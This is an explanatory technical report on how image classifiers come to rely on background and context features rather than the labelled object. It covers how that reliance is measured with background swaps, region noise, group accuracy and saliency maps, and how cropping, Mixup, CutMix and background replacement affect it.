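# How training methods steer image classifiers toward the object, and why their predictions can still fail

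## Object features, context features and why training learns both

An image classifier is a program that labels what a picture shows, usually with a confidence score. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran three photographs of cows through a commercial classifier, ClarifAI. The top labels for cows on an Alpine pasture were "cow" and "pasture", both at 0.99. For a cow on a beach, the top five labels were "no person", "water", "beach", "outdoors" and "seashore". For the third photograph, also taken by the water, the classifier returned "mammal" at 0.96 but not "cow".

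The beach photograph contains two kinds of evidence. The head shape, legs and hide are object features, which are properties of the labelled object that help to identify its class. (Researchers also call these "core" or "foreground" features.) The sand and surf are context features, which are properties of anything else in the image, such as the background, a neighbouring object or a watermark.

Neighbouring objects matter as much as scenery. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collects 124 misleading correlations found in models that answer questions about images. In one example, a model assumes that a person walking with ski poles is skiing. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) points to sports classes in ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, where people often appear beside the equipment named in the label. Backgrounds have also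 continued to matter since 2018, recently in CLIP, a vision-language model that classifies an image by finding the closest text description. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) lists CLIP's top predictions for images with a railway track in the background as locomotive, bullet train and freight car.

### How a classifier turns a picture into a label

Training uses a large set of labelled images. For each image, the network computes a score for every class and converts the scores into probabilities. A loss function then measures the error, usually as cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the true class. Gradient descent changes every adjustable weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over the whole set many times. Standard training, also called empirical risk minimisation, minimises the average loss with no special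 treatment of context. A photo of a cow, for example, is labelled only with the word "cow", and nothing in the procedure marks which pixels belong to the animal.

The network can be divided into two parts, an encoder and an output layer. The encoder turns the pixels into a list of numbers, called features. The output layer multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results to give the class scores. A network can therefore have a good object feature in its encoder but give it little weight in the output layer.

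The two main encoder designs are convolutional networks and vision transformers. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, and each filter responds to a few neighbouring pixels. Each later layer slides filters over the previous layer's responses, so its units depend on a larger region of the image. The network typically ends by averaging over all positions, including those that show the cow and those that show grass. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and represents each patch as a vector. In every layer, a mechanism called attention updates each vector with a weighted sum of all the others, with weights computed from the patches' content. The vector for a patch of the cow's hide can therefore include information about sand in a far corner from the first layer on. Both designs end with a summary of the whole image, though the cow may fill only a small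 part of it.

A network's design can rule out some strategies. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small fully connected network, which has a separate weight for every pixel, to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and moons were in the other two corners. The network learned the positions, and its accuracy fell to chance when they changed. They note that the design of a convolutional network would have prevented it from using this strategy. Convolution doesn't prevent a network from relying on grass, though, because grass is as much a local pattern as an animal's hide.

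### Why using the background lowers the training error

Backgrounds carry a lot of information about labels. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers on images with the object removed, and these still reached about 40 to 50% accuracy over nine classes, compared with 11% for guessing. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (2023) explains that minimising average error leads a predictor to use any informative feature, including one whose relation to the label may change in other settings. *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) shows that even the Bayes-optimal classifier, which makes the fewest errors possible on a given distribution, uses informative features of the environment, so this behaviour is not a defect of optimisation.

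A small calculation based on Waterbirds, a semi-synthetic dataset widely used in this field, shows how large the effect can be. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) reports that 95% of the training images of waterbirds have a water background and 95% of those of landbirds have a land background. The calculation keeps the 95% but assumes that the two classes are equally common and that the bird's appearance and the background are independent given the class. Among waterbirds, for example, the bird's appearance then gives no information about the background.

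Evidence of this kind adds up most easily as log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of a class. Even odds give 0. A probability of 88% gives 2, and 95% gives ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. For independent cues, *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* proves the rule

log-odds(class given both cues) = log-odds(class given object) + log-odds(class given background) − log-odds(class)

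and with equally common classes the last term is zero. Suppose the bird's appearance supports the true class with log-odds of 2.

| Background | Combined log-odds | Probability of the true class, both cues used | Probability of the true class, background ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the class | 2 + 2.94 = 4.94 | 99% | 88% |
| Conflicts with the class | 2 − 2.94 = −0.94 | 28% | 88% |

With a conflicting background the classifier errs, although the evidence from the bird is the same as before.

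On the training distribution, the gain on matching images is clearly worth that error. Suppose the object cue contributes log-odds of 2 in every image, so that it points to the right class in 88% of them. The background contributes 2.94, so a classifier that combines the cues follows the background whenever they disagree, and it is right 95% of the time. Ignoring the background lowers accuracy by seven points and raises the average cross-entropy from about 0.13 to 0.37. But on a set of images where only half the backgrounds match, the combining classifier is right half the time, while the object-only classifier is still right 88% of the time.

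The results of an experiment on artificial data in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* match this arithmetic. A stable cue predicted the label correctly 75% of the time in every dataset. An unstable cue was correct 95% and 70% of the time in two training sets, but only 10% of the time in the test set. Standard training reached 9.9% accuracy on the test set, while a method that penalises cues whose relation to the label varies between training sets reached 74.9%.

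The strength of object evidence varies in real images. A conflicting background with log-odds of 2.94 overturns the prediction only if the bird supplies less than that. If a large, sharp bird supplies log-odds of 4, the model still gives the correct class a probability of about 74%. A model can therefore get more conflicting images right either by giving less weight to the background or by extracting more evidence from the bird, and accuracy alone is not enough to tell which.

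### When the object alone would be enough

Context helps in the calculation because the object cue is imperfect, but often the object cue is perfect. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that the bird's body determines the label in Waterbirds. The best classifier on the training distribution therefore uses the bird alone, and it remains the best when backgrounds change. Standard training could find this classifier but frequently does not.

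They reproduce the failure in a linear model with 300 inputs. One input equals the label. Another, scaled up tenfold, agrees with the label in 90% of training examples. The remaining 298 are noise. After training on 1,000 examples, the model classified all of them correctly, but it scored under 40% on test data where the scaled input agreed with the label only 10% of the time. The model fails because gradient descent, once it can separate the classes, moves toward the max-margin solution, which is the smallest set of weights that classifies every training example correctly by a fixed margin. Because the scaled input is large, a small weight on it gives a wide margin on 90% of the examples, and the model fits the other 10% by memorising their noise. In total, this takes smaller weights than relying on the input that equals the label. The model had fewer weights than examples, so an excess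 of parameters cannot explain the failure.

The factor of ten has a counterpart in photographs. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, how easily a network can extract it. They trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on images containing a circle and a square whose colours each partly predicted the class. The network relied more on the shape that covered more pixels, even when that shape was less predictive. On pictures sampled from Waterbirds, they held the bird's predictivity at 99% and varied the background's. Accuracy on images where the bird and background indicated different classes fell further than it would for a Bayes-optimal classifier. It rose again when they enlarged the bird, or removed patches or colour from the background.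 The large size of backgrounds appears to account for a good part of the problem.

The theory is less settled than the experiments. Hermann and colleagues prove that linear networks have no bias toward available features while ReLU networks do, but their proof assumes very little variation within each class. Lim and colleagues drop that assumption and find that shortcut features dominate in linear networks too. They use the neural tangent kernel, which describes how a network's outputs change during training. The kernel splits what the network has to learn into patterns, each with an eigenvalue λ, and the error on a pattern shrinks with time t as e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate. If images cluster by background, the patterns tied to the largest clusters have the largest eigenvalues, so the network learns them fastest.

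That head start lasts through training. In the trained linear network, a pattern's influence still grows with its cluster's share of the data, as long as the images within a cluster differ from one another. Lim and colleagues also show that shortcut features can still dominate when the training method controls the margin, so Puli and colleagues' max-margin account cannot be complete. Both groups prove their results for linear models and support them with experiments on larger networks. Their work establishes that these mechanisms exist, but it is not known how much of the error on real photographs each one explains.

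Classifiers can still learn the object when context features are easier to learn. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, trained small networks on artificial data in which a simple spurious feature usually agreed with a more complex core feature. Making the spurious feature simpler or more strongly correlated slowed the learning of the core feature, sometimes drastically. Yet with an unlimited supply of fresh examples, the networks eventually learned the core feature perfectly, even when the two features agreed 99% of the time. Separate groups of neurons encoded the two features, and the spurious group and its output-layer weights remained after the networks had learned the core feature. The theoretical analysis in *Freeze then Train* (2022) guarantees useful core features only when they are less noisy than the spurious ones. Still, trained classifiers usually seem to have learned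 both, which is why some remedies retrain only the output layer.

### Distribution shift, shortcuts and reliable inference

Distribution shift is a difference between the images a model was trained on and the images people use it on. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) distinguishes changes in how often each class appears from changes in the images within a class, as when cows appear on beaches. A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but may not hold where people use the model. A shortcut is a decision rule that relies on such a link and fails when the link breaks.

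Shortcuts are hard to notice because developers usually split one collection at random into training and test images, so a shortcut that works on the training images also tends to work on the test images. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on X-rays from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the rate differed between hospitals.

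However, context features are not always shortcuts. In *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025) argue against dismissing every frequent pairing of object and background as spurious, because an unclear object can sometimes be identified from its surroundings.

In this report, reliable inference means predictions that stay correct when the setting changes but the object's class does not. The closest idea in Geirhos and colleagues is the "intended solution", a rule that uses the features people meant it to use and so also works on shifted data. Reliable inference concerns only whether predictions are correct, and a classifier that relies on the object can still be wrong. For example, Geirhos and colleagues show a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin texture, which standard networks classify as an elephant because they rely on texture, a property of the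 object.

For every method, we therefore need to answer separately how far it moves a model toward object features and whether that makes the model's predictions reliable.

Beery and colleagues' main experiment suggests that the answers can differ. They trained a classifier on animal photographs from ten automatic wildlife cameras, then tested it on photographs from those sites and from nine new ones in the same region. On whole images, the error was 19% at the familiar sites and 41% at the new ones. When they trained and tested on crops around the animal, which remove most of the background, the errors fell to 8% and 20%. Cropping greatly reduced the error at both sets of sites, but it was still more than twice as high at the new ones. The crops keep some background, and the sites also differ in lighting and camera type, so these figures cannot show how much of the remaining gap comes from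 context.

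## How reliance on the object and on context is measured

Beery and colleagues' camera sites differed in more than their backgrounds, so isolating the effect of context requires changing the context while keeping the object the same. Researchers can paste the object onto a new background, add noise to one region of the image, or compare accuracy between groups of images that pair the same classes with different surroundings. They can also measure reliance on the object without changing the context, by using saliency maps to estimate which pixels influenced a prediction and checking how many of those pixels lie on the object.

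### Swapping the background

Xiao and colleagues built ImageNet-9 in 2020 to measure how much classifiers depend on backgrounds. They merged ImageNet's narrow classes into nine broad ones: dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish. They did this because too few images in each narrow class had a bounding box, a rectangle marking the object's location. The dataset has 5,045 training images and 450 test images per class.

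They then cut out the objects with GrabCut, an algorithm that separates an object from its surroundings, and produced seven edited versions of the dataset. They also removed bad cut-outs from the test set by hand. The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, trained on a larger set of unedited images from the same nine classes.

| Version | Object | Background | Accuracy |
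|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Unchanged | Unchanged | 96.3% |
| Mixed-Same | Cut-out | From an image of the same class | 89.9% |
| Mixed-Rand | Cut-out | From an image of a random class | 75.6% |
| Mixed-Next | Cut-out | From an image of the next class on the list | 71.2% |
| Only-FG | Cut-out | Black | 84.1% |
| No-FG | Black silhouette | Unchanged | 55.8% |
| Only-BG-B | Black rectangle | Unchanged | 34.0% |
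| Only-BG-T | Covered with strips of background | Unchanged | 43.6% |

The background gap measures reliance on the background as accuracy on Mixed-Same minus accuracy on Mixed-Rand, which is 14.3 points for this model. Images in both sets are made by cutting and pasting, which leaves rough edges and sometimes traces of the old background. These defects could cause errors even in a classifier that ignored backgrounds completely, so Mixed-Rand is compared with Mixed-Same, where the images have the same defects but the backgrounds still suit the class. The drop from Original to Mixed-Rand is larger, at 20.7 points. The extra 6.4 points reflect the editing, or the loss of whatever linked the object to its own particular surroundings.

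This correction changes how models compare. A ResNet-50 trained on all of ImageNet scored 96.2% on Original, 82.3% on Mixed-Same and 76.3% on Mixed-Rand. Its drop from Original to Mixed-Rand is 19.9 points, almost the same as for the model trained on nine classes, but its background gap is only 6.0 points. Xiao and colleagues tested whether ImageNet's finer classes or larger number of images accounted for the difference, but neither explained much of it.

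The background-only versions measure how well a model can predict the class without the object, although they still reveal a little about it. A black rectangle shows roughly how large the object was. A model trained only on objects against black backgrounds still scored about 23% on the background-only images, roughly twice the rate for guessing. No-FG reveals more because it preserves the object's outline. Xiao and colleagues chose not to fill the hole with a generative model because it might have learned to complete a flower by adding an insect.

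A model can have a small background gap and still have learned a lot about backgrounds, because stronger evidence from the object can outweigh a misleading background that the model still uses, as with the log-odds for Waterbirds. *Time for a Background Check!* (Sehwag, Oak and colleagues, 2020) therefore measured two properties separately. Background invariance is how well accuracy holds up when the background changes, and background influence is how well the model predicts the class from the background when a mask hides the object. Across 32 networks, both increased with the network's expressive power. Xiao and colleagues' results show the same pattern in two networks trained on ImageNet. ResNet-50 had higher accuracy on Only-BG-T than the compact MobileNetV3-Small (17.8% versus 15.7%) but a smaller background gap (6.0 points versus 13.6).

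The gap also doesn't measure accuracy. A network trained on Mixed-Rand scored about 71% on both test sets, so its gap is nearly zero, and a classifier that guesses at random has a gap of zero too.

The gap is an average, so it doesn't show how badly the worst backgrounds can mislead a model. Xiao and colleagues searched for backgrounds that would make the classifier ignore the object and predict the background's class, and found at least one for 87.5% of the foregrounds. The most effective insect background made the classifier label up to 52% of the non-insect objects as insects. The classifier can still reach 75.6% accuracy on random backgrounds because a foreground counts toward the 87.5% if just one of the many backgrounds causes this error.

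They also estimated that a model trained on the original nine-class images needed the background to classify about 35% of the test images correctly, counting those it got right in Original but wrong in Mixed-Rand. This estimate is probably too high because it doesn't correct for the effect of editing the images. The same model's accuracy fell 12 points from Original to Mixed-Same, even though the backgrounds in Mixed-Same still matched the class.

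*ImageNet-BG* (Piekarek and Szyc, 2025), a newer toolkit, extends background swapping to far more classes. Its 434,121 images show objects from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with object masks, placed on photographs of scenes and textures or on white, black or random noise. ConvNeXt-L, a large modern convolutional network, was the most robust of the models tested, with a drop of 6.4 points on real backgrounds.

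That figure depends heavily on which classes the average includes. Human annotators rated how well each class survives the transfer to a new background, considering the detail, crop, size and distinctiveness of the cut-outs. In the supplement to the paper, Piekarek and Szyc give the drop on real backgrounds for different selections:

| Model | Drop over all classes | Drop over the best-rated classes |
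|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 9.5 points | 4.9 points |
| ResNet-152 | 14.2 points | 9.3 points |
| ViT-L, a large vision transformer | 18.0 points | 12.3 points |

Some of the largest drops are for objects that would be hard to recognise alone. Average accuracy fell from 98.4% to 10.2% on maypoles and from 85.1% to 10.5% on seat belts. A cut-out maypole is just a pole, so the drop is poor evidence that a model should have recognised it. Accuracy on some other classes improved on a new background, such as loudspeakers, which rose from 62.2% to 80.1%. The drops are all measured from accuracy on unedited images, so they include the accuracy lost to cutting and pasting, which the background gap is meant to exclude.

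Fatima et al. (2025) found in *Corner Cases* that most pretrained models rely heavily on the background when the object is small and far from the centre. One model can therefore get different results on two test sets only because their objects differ in size. Collections of unedited photographs, such as CounterAnimal, avoid pasting artefacts, but their animals also differ from one background to the next.

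### Adding noise to one region

Background swapping never damages the object, so it can't show whether a model would perform worse without the object or without the context. Researchers can make that comparison by adding noise to either region. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, 2022) introduced RIVAL10, a set of about 26,000 ImageNet images in ten classes: bird, car, cat, deer, dog, equine, frog, plane, ship and truck. Paid annotators outlined the object in each image and marked 18 kinds of attribute, such as wings, wheels and floppy ears.

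The test adds random Gaussian noise to either the object or everything else, using the mask to separate the two, and clips pixel values outside the valid range. This was repeated ten times at each of seven noise levels, for about 350,000 trials per model. To compare models with different training, each encoder was frozen and only a new output layer was trained on RIVAL10. Every model then scored above 90% on clean images, so differences under noise have little to do with differences in basic ability.

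The result is a score called relative foreground sensitivity, or RFS:

RFS = (a_bg − a_fg) / (2 min(ā, 1 − ā))

Here a_bg is accuracy with noise on the background, a_fg is accuracy with noise on the object, and ā is their mean. A positive RFS means that noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background. Suppose a model's accuracy is 0.80 with background noise and 0.60 with object noise. The difference is 0.20 and the mean is 0.70, so RFS = 0.20 / (2 × 0.30) = 0.33.

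The denominator is the largest difference possible for a given mean. With a mean of 0.70, the most extreme pair is 1.00 and 0.40, which differ by 0.60. The model's actual difference is a third of that. Without this step, a model that resists all noise well would appear to treat the two regions alike, because both of its accuracies would be close to 1. The division keeps the score between −1 and 1, but it can also make small differences look important:

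| Accuracy, background noise | Accuracy, object noise | Mean | RFS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.50 |

In each of the first three pairs, the two accuracies differ by 20 points, but the RFS scores are quite different. The two-point difference in the last row gives a higher RFS than the 20-point difference in the second row. RFS is therefore best read beside the two accuracies, especially when the noise is weak.

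The ranking of models can also depend on the noise level. Moayeri and colleagues found that the RFS of vision transformers rose as they added more noise, while that of ResNets stayed mostly stable. At low noise, transformers sometimes scored below ResNets. Object size is another possible confound, since equal noise per pixel adds more total noise to a larger region. Moayeri and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the analysis with the total noise held equal.

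A low RFS is harder to interpret. The model may use the background as evidence for the class, or noise in the background may disrupt how the encoder processes the object. In a related test, Moayeri and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with plain grey and trained a new output layer on the resulting features. Only the transformers kept their accuracy. Either the other encoders had too few object features, or the grey background had disrupted those features. RFS can't distinguish between these explanations, but in both cases the model depends on the object's surroundings in a way that could cause errors.

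RFS can also be computed for a single image, using the probability of the true class in place of accuracy. Images of ships often had negative scores across several models, meaning that noise on the surroundings lowered this probability more than noise on the ship did. A model's overall RFS therefore depends partly on which classes are in the test set.

### Comparing groups of images

Group tests sort the test images by class and context and compute accuracy separately for each combination, without needing noise or matched pairs of images. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) created the Waterbirds dataset for this purpose in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They took photographs from CUB, a dataset of bird species with a mask for every bird, and labelled seabirds and waterfowl as waterbirds and all other species as landbirds. They then pasted each bird onto a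 photograph of either water (an ocean or lake) or land (a bamboo or broadleaf forest). The two classes and two kinds of background make four groups.

The training set keeps the 95% match between bird and background described earlier. It has 4,795 images, of which only 56 show waterbirds on land. In the test set, half the birds of each class are on water and half on land, so that the rare combinations have enough images for a reliable estimate. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest of the group accuracies:

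worst-group accuracy = minimum over groups g of (correct predictions in g / images in g)

A ResNet-50 with standard training had an average accuracy of 97.3% but a worst-group accuracy of 60.0%. The average is so high partly because Sagawa and colleagues weight each group by its share of the training set, to estimate accuracy on data like the training data. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of that set. If a model got 60% of them right and made no other errors, its weighted average would be 99.5%. With equal weights for the four groups, it would be 90%. Average accuracies on Waterbirds are therefore comparable only between papers that use the same weights.

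The baseline for worst-group accuracy also depends on how the standard network is trained. The 60.0% is for a network trained for 300 passes over the data. After a single pass it was 6.7%, and with a strong penalty on large weights it was 21.3%. Average accuracy stayed above 93% in all three cases. A method that reaches about 60% could therefore appear to gain more than 50 points or almost none, depending on the baseline.

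A low score for one group doesn't prove that context is the cause. By the 5% rule, a training set with 56 waterbirds on land has about 1,120 waterbirds in total, which is less than a quarter of its images. A classifier that favoured the more common class would do badly on waterbirds against any background. Comparing accuracy for waterbirds on land and waterbirds on water can rule out this explanation.

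UrbanCars adds a second context feature. Its composite images each show an urban or country type of car against an urban or country background, next to an object such as a traffic light or a cow. Two car types, two backgrounds and two kinds of neighbouring object make eight groups. To do well on all of them, a model has to classify the car correctly even when both the background and the neighbouring object are misleading. A model that does not use backgrounds but still relies on the neighbouring object would do well on Waterbirds-style tests and fail on UrbanCars.

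*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 vision-language models on UrbanCars without further training. The models chose between descriptions such as "a photo of a sedan car" and "a photo of a jeep car". ImageNet accuracy predicted worst-group accuracy poorly, with a rank correlation of 0.27. Two models scored 83.1% and 83.0% on ImageNet, but their worst-group accuracies on UrbanCars were 86.4% and 31.2%.

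With two classes, 31.2% is well below chance, so the second model made systematic errors on at least one group. Context could explain this, but so could the wording of the descriptions, if the model matches most cars to "sedan" or most to "jeep". Here too, comparing the model's accuracy on the same car type in different surroundings would help identify the cause.

Group tests also cover only the context features that someone has labeled. Waterbirds has groups for water and land but none for lighting, camera angle or the size of the bird. A model can have equal accuracy in all four groups and still depend on any of these.

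### Comparing saliency maps with object masks

A saliency map marks the pixels that a given method identifies as influencing the prediction. GradCAM, one of the most common methods, works on a late layer of the network, where each feature still has a rough position in the image. It computes how strongly the class score responds to each feature, multiplies the features by these values and adds them up to produce a coarse heat map. To score the map, researchers often keep only its stronger half and compute the intersection over union with the object mask, which is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover.

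On RIVAL10, Moayeri and colleagues found that the average overlap was similar across models whose RFS differed widely, even though overlap seems the most direct measure of all. One likely reason is that a feature's position in a late layer doesn't reliably show where its information came from. As the earlier account of convolution and attention explains, a late-layer feature located on a bird may include information about the branch behind it. The map would then highlight the bird even if the model was relying on the branch.

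Overlap also depends on how much of the object a model uses. If a classifier recognises dogs by the face alone, and the face is a quarter of the dog, a map that correctly marks just the face has an overlap of 0.25, while a map that covers the whole dog and an equal area of grass has an overlap of 0.5.

Saliency maps can overstate a model's reliance on either the object or the context. *Lost in Context* (2024) gives an example in which the map highlights a sofa, although the paper attributes the model's predictions, such as lakeside and coast, to the surroundings. *Feature salience* (2026) reports the opposite error in an experiment with watermarks. Some models learned from images where the watermark was linked to the class, others from images where it was equally common in every class, and others from images without watermarks. In all three cases, every saliency method gave the watermark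 about twice the image's average importance. The same areas were close to average when the test image had no watermark. The most likely explanation, at least for the models and images in this experiment, is that the methods respond to brightness and contrast. A highlighted watermark therefore does not prove that the model learned to use it.

Even an accurate map may not match the object mask, since the mask shows where the object is and the model may have used something else. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) avoids this problem with artificial images in which only the object can predict the class. Each image shows one of six geometric shapes on a crowded scene from the *Where's Waldo?* books, and the distribution of scenes is the same for every shape. Models reached about 99% accuracy on new scenes, so they must have used the shapes. Any saliency on the scenery is therefore an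 error of the method, whereas saliency on the background of an ordinary photograph may be correct.

Developers often treat saliency on the background as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the model has learned accidental patterns in its training data. In December 2025, Sielemann, Barner and colleagues tested this assumption in *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, using computer-generated images of German traffic signs. They produced six datasets with 82 classes of sign. Three datasets showed each sign in its most probable surroundings, such as a wildlife warning in the countryside, and the other three used random surroundings. Within each group of three, the datasets differed in how much the camera angle varied.

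They trained a ResNet-50 and two sizes of ConvNeXt on each dataset. They then computed the share of positive saliency that fell on the sign in 200 test images of each class, all with typical surroundings and a fixed camera angle. Besides GradCAM, they used Kernel SHAP, which hides random parts of the image and estimates each part's contribution from the changes in the prediction.

Training with typical surroundings usually moved saliency toward the background, as expected, but the effect was small. With Kernel SHAP, the share of saliency on the sign was 0.005 to 0.026 lower in eight of the nine comparisons. The Kernel SHAP and GradCAM results didn't always match. For the larger ConvNeXt and a fixed camera angle, typical surroundings lowered the share from 0.66 to 0.63 with Kernel SHAP but raised it from 0.55 to 0.59 with GradCAM.

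The choice of task had a larger effect than the link between sign and surroundings. When Sielemann and colleagues trained networks only on circular, only on triangular or only on rectangular signs, with the same kind of link between signs and surroundings in the training images, the share of saliency on the sign rose by 0.027 to 0.080. They suggest that a network has to look at the boundary between sign and background to recognise the sign's shape, and no longer needs to when all signs have the same shape. The single-shape tasks also had 25 classes instead of 82, so shape may not be the only cause.

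Higher background saliency wasn't associated with lower accuracy on familiar data. Networks trained on signs in typical surroundings consistently classified such signs better than networks trained with random surroundings, but they made more errors when the surroundings became random. The larger ConvNeXt, trained with typical surroundings and a fixed camera angle, misclassified 0.11% of typical images and 0.20% of random ones. Sielemann and colleagues conclude that background saliency can reflect the data and the task as well as poor learning, and that developers should investigate its cause before treating it as a fault. Their signs were easy to recognise, with accuracy above 99% in every test, so the experiment can't show whether background saliency would predict failures on harder images.

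## Data augmentation by cropping, mixing and background replacement

The traffic-sign networks trained on typical surroundings made more errors when these became random. Data augmentation can address this problem without new photographs. During training, a program alters each image, usually at random, so the network receives a slightly different version every time.

Whether an augmentation reduces reliance on context depends on whether the background still predicts the label afterward. In the Waterbirds calculation, a background that matches the class in 95% of images contributes log-odds of 2.94. Flipping every image left to right leaves this value unchanged, because each bird keeps its background. Pasting each bird onto a background from a randomly chosen class reduces it to zero.

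### Cropping, Mixup and CutMix

Random cropping picks a rectangle of random size and position, enlarges it to the network's input size and keeps the label. In a common setting, the rectangle covers between 8% and 100% of the image. Most crops contain at least part of the object, but some contain none. A crop of bare grass from a photograph of a cow still has the label "cow", and the network can only lower its loss on that crop by treating grass as evidence for cows.

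How often a random crop misses the object depends on where the object is. Suppose the object fills a box 30% as wide and 30% as tall as the image, and the crop is half as wide and half as tall as the image. If the object is in the exact centre, every possible crop contains some of it. If it is in a corner, a randomly placed crop overlaps it horizontally 60% of the time and vertically 60% of the time, so 64% of crops miss it completely. ImageNet's objects tend to be near the centre, as Nauen, Moser and colleagues note in *ForAug* (2025), so crops of its images miss the object less often.

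Mixup blends two training images pixel by pixel and blends their labels in the same proportions:

x = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂ and y = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

Here x₁ and x₂ are the images, y₁ and y₂ are their labels written as class probabilities, and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.7, blending a photo of a cow on grass with one of a camel on sand gives an image labeled 70% cow and 30% camel. The background is also 70% grass and 30% sand, so it predicts the new label as well as it predicted the old ones.

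CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image onto another and divides the label in proportion to area. If a rectangle from the camel photograph covers 30% of the cow photograph, the label is again 70% cow and 30% camel. But the rectangle may contain only sand, so that the label includes a camel that isn't in the picture. It may also hide the cow. Because scenery fills most of the area in many photographs, the proportion of grass to sand can predict a CutMix label better than the visible animals can. CutMix also puts cows next to sand, which is rare in the original photographs, but the added sand shifts the label toward "camel".

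| Augmentation | Object | Background | Label | Does the background still predict the label? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random crop | Whole, partial or missing | Part of the same photograph | Unchanged | Yes |
| Mixup | Both objects, faded | Both backgrounds, faded | Blended by λ | Yes |
| CutMix | Either may be partial or missing | Pieces of both | Blended by area | Yes |
| Replacement within the class | Cut-out | From the same class | Unchanged | Yes |
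| Replacement across classes | Cut-out | From a random class | Unchanged | No |

### Does heavy augmentation increase reliance on the background?

In 2022, Moayeri and colleagues used RIVAL10 to compare vision transformers (ViTs) with data-efficient image transformers (DeiTs), which have a similar design but learn from less data with the help of heavy augmentation. The DeiTs had much lower RFS, the score that compares the harm done by noise on the object and on the background. Many of their scores on single images were negative, meaning that noise on the background did more harm, while the ViTs were highly sensitive to the object in every class examined. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the augmentation may have made DeiTs more sensitive to backgrounds.

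However, the ViTs were also trained on ImageNet-21k, which is larger than the ImageNet-1k set used for the DeiTs, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the augmentation from that of the extra data.

Nauen and colleagues avoided this confound by training both kinds of model on ImageNet-1k. Their DeiT recipe used random crops of varying size, Mixup and CutMix, while their ViT recipe used milder crops and CutMix without Mixup. They tested the models on composite images with the object in the centre, on either its original background or a random one. The table shows how many points of accuracy each model lost on random backgrounds.

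| Object size in a 224-pixel image | ViT-S | DeiT-S | ViT-B | DeiT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 pixels | 30.2 | 33.2 | 23.9 | 32.3 |
| 84 pixels | 25.5 | 25.7 | 24.2 | 25.0 |
| 112 pixels | 15.7 | 14.5 | 18.4 | 15.0 |

The DeiTs lost more accuracy with the smallest objects but less with the largest, so heavier augmentation did not consistently increase dependence on the background. The recipes also differed in optimiser and learning rate, and a background swap doesn't measure the same thing as RFS. Still, these results make it less likely that augmentation alone explains the large difference on RIVAL10.

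*Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026) gives evidence that augmentation can do harm. Roder and Schweighofer trained a pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds with ordinary crops and flips, then again with Mixup, CutMix and random colour changes added. The added augmentations barely changed worst-group accuracy (74.9% to 74.3%) when the training set contained all four combinations of bird and background, but lowered it from 33.4% to 15.9% when waterbirds on land and landbirds on water were removed from the training set. They also lowered worst-group accuracy by 22 to 58 points on all six versions of Spawrious, a set of generated images of four dog breeds in six kinds of scenery.

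Roder and Schweighofer suspect that the heavy augmentation strengthened the network's bias toward backgrounds. Validation accuracy on Waterbirds was similar with and without it, so a general failure to learn probably doesn't explain the result there. But they added three augmentations at once, and colour changes also distort the object. With a ViT and all four Waterbirds groups, worst-group accuracy rose from 63.1% to 66.0%, a smaller difference than the variation between runs. Mixup and CutMix didn't protect networks from misleading backgrounds in these tests, but the experiments don't show how much harm each one does.

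### Replacing the background

Background replacement can break the link directly. The procedure has five steps:

1. Find the pixels that belong to the labelled object.
2. Cut the object out and fill the hole it leaves in the photograph.
3. Choose a background from another photograph, or generate a new one.
4. Paste the object onto this background, often at a new size and position, and keep the object's label.
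5. Train the network on these composites, with or without the original photographs.

The third step determines whether the link remains. The fifth step usually updates the whole network, but some methods retrain only the output layer on the composites.

Xiao and colleagues tested background replacement in 2020 by training a ResNet-50 on Mixed-Rand, their images with random backgrounds. Its accuracy was 17.3 points higher on random backgrounds than that of the same network trained on the original images, and 22.3 points higher on Mixed-Next, where the background never matches the class. With the object removed, its accuracy was about 15%, barely better than guessing. Its accuracy varied by at most 3.8 points across the five test sets that show the correct object.

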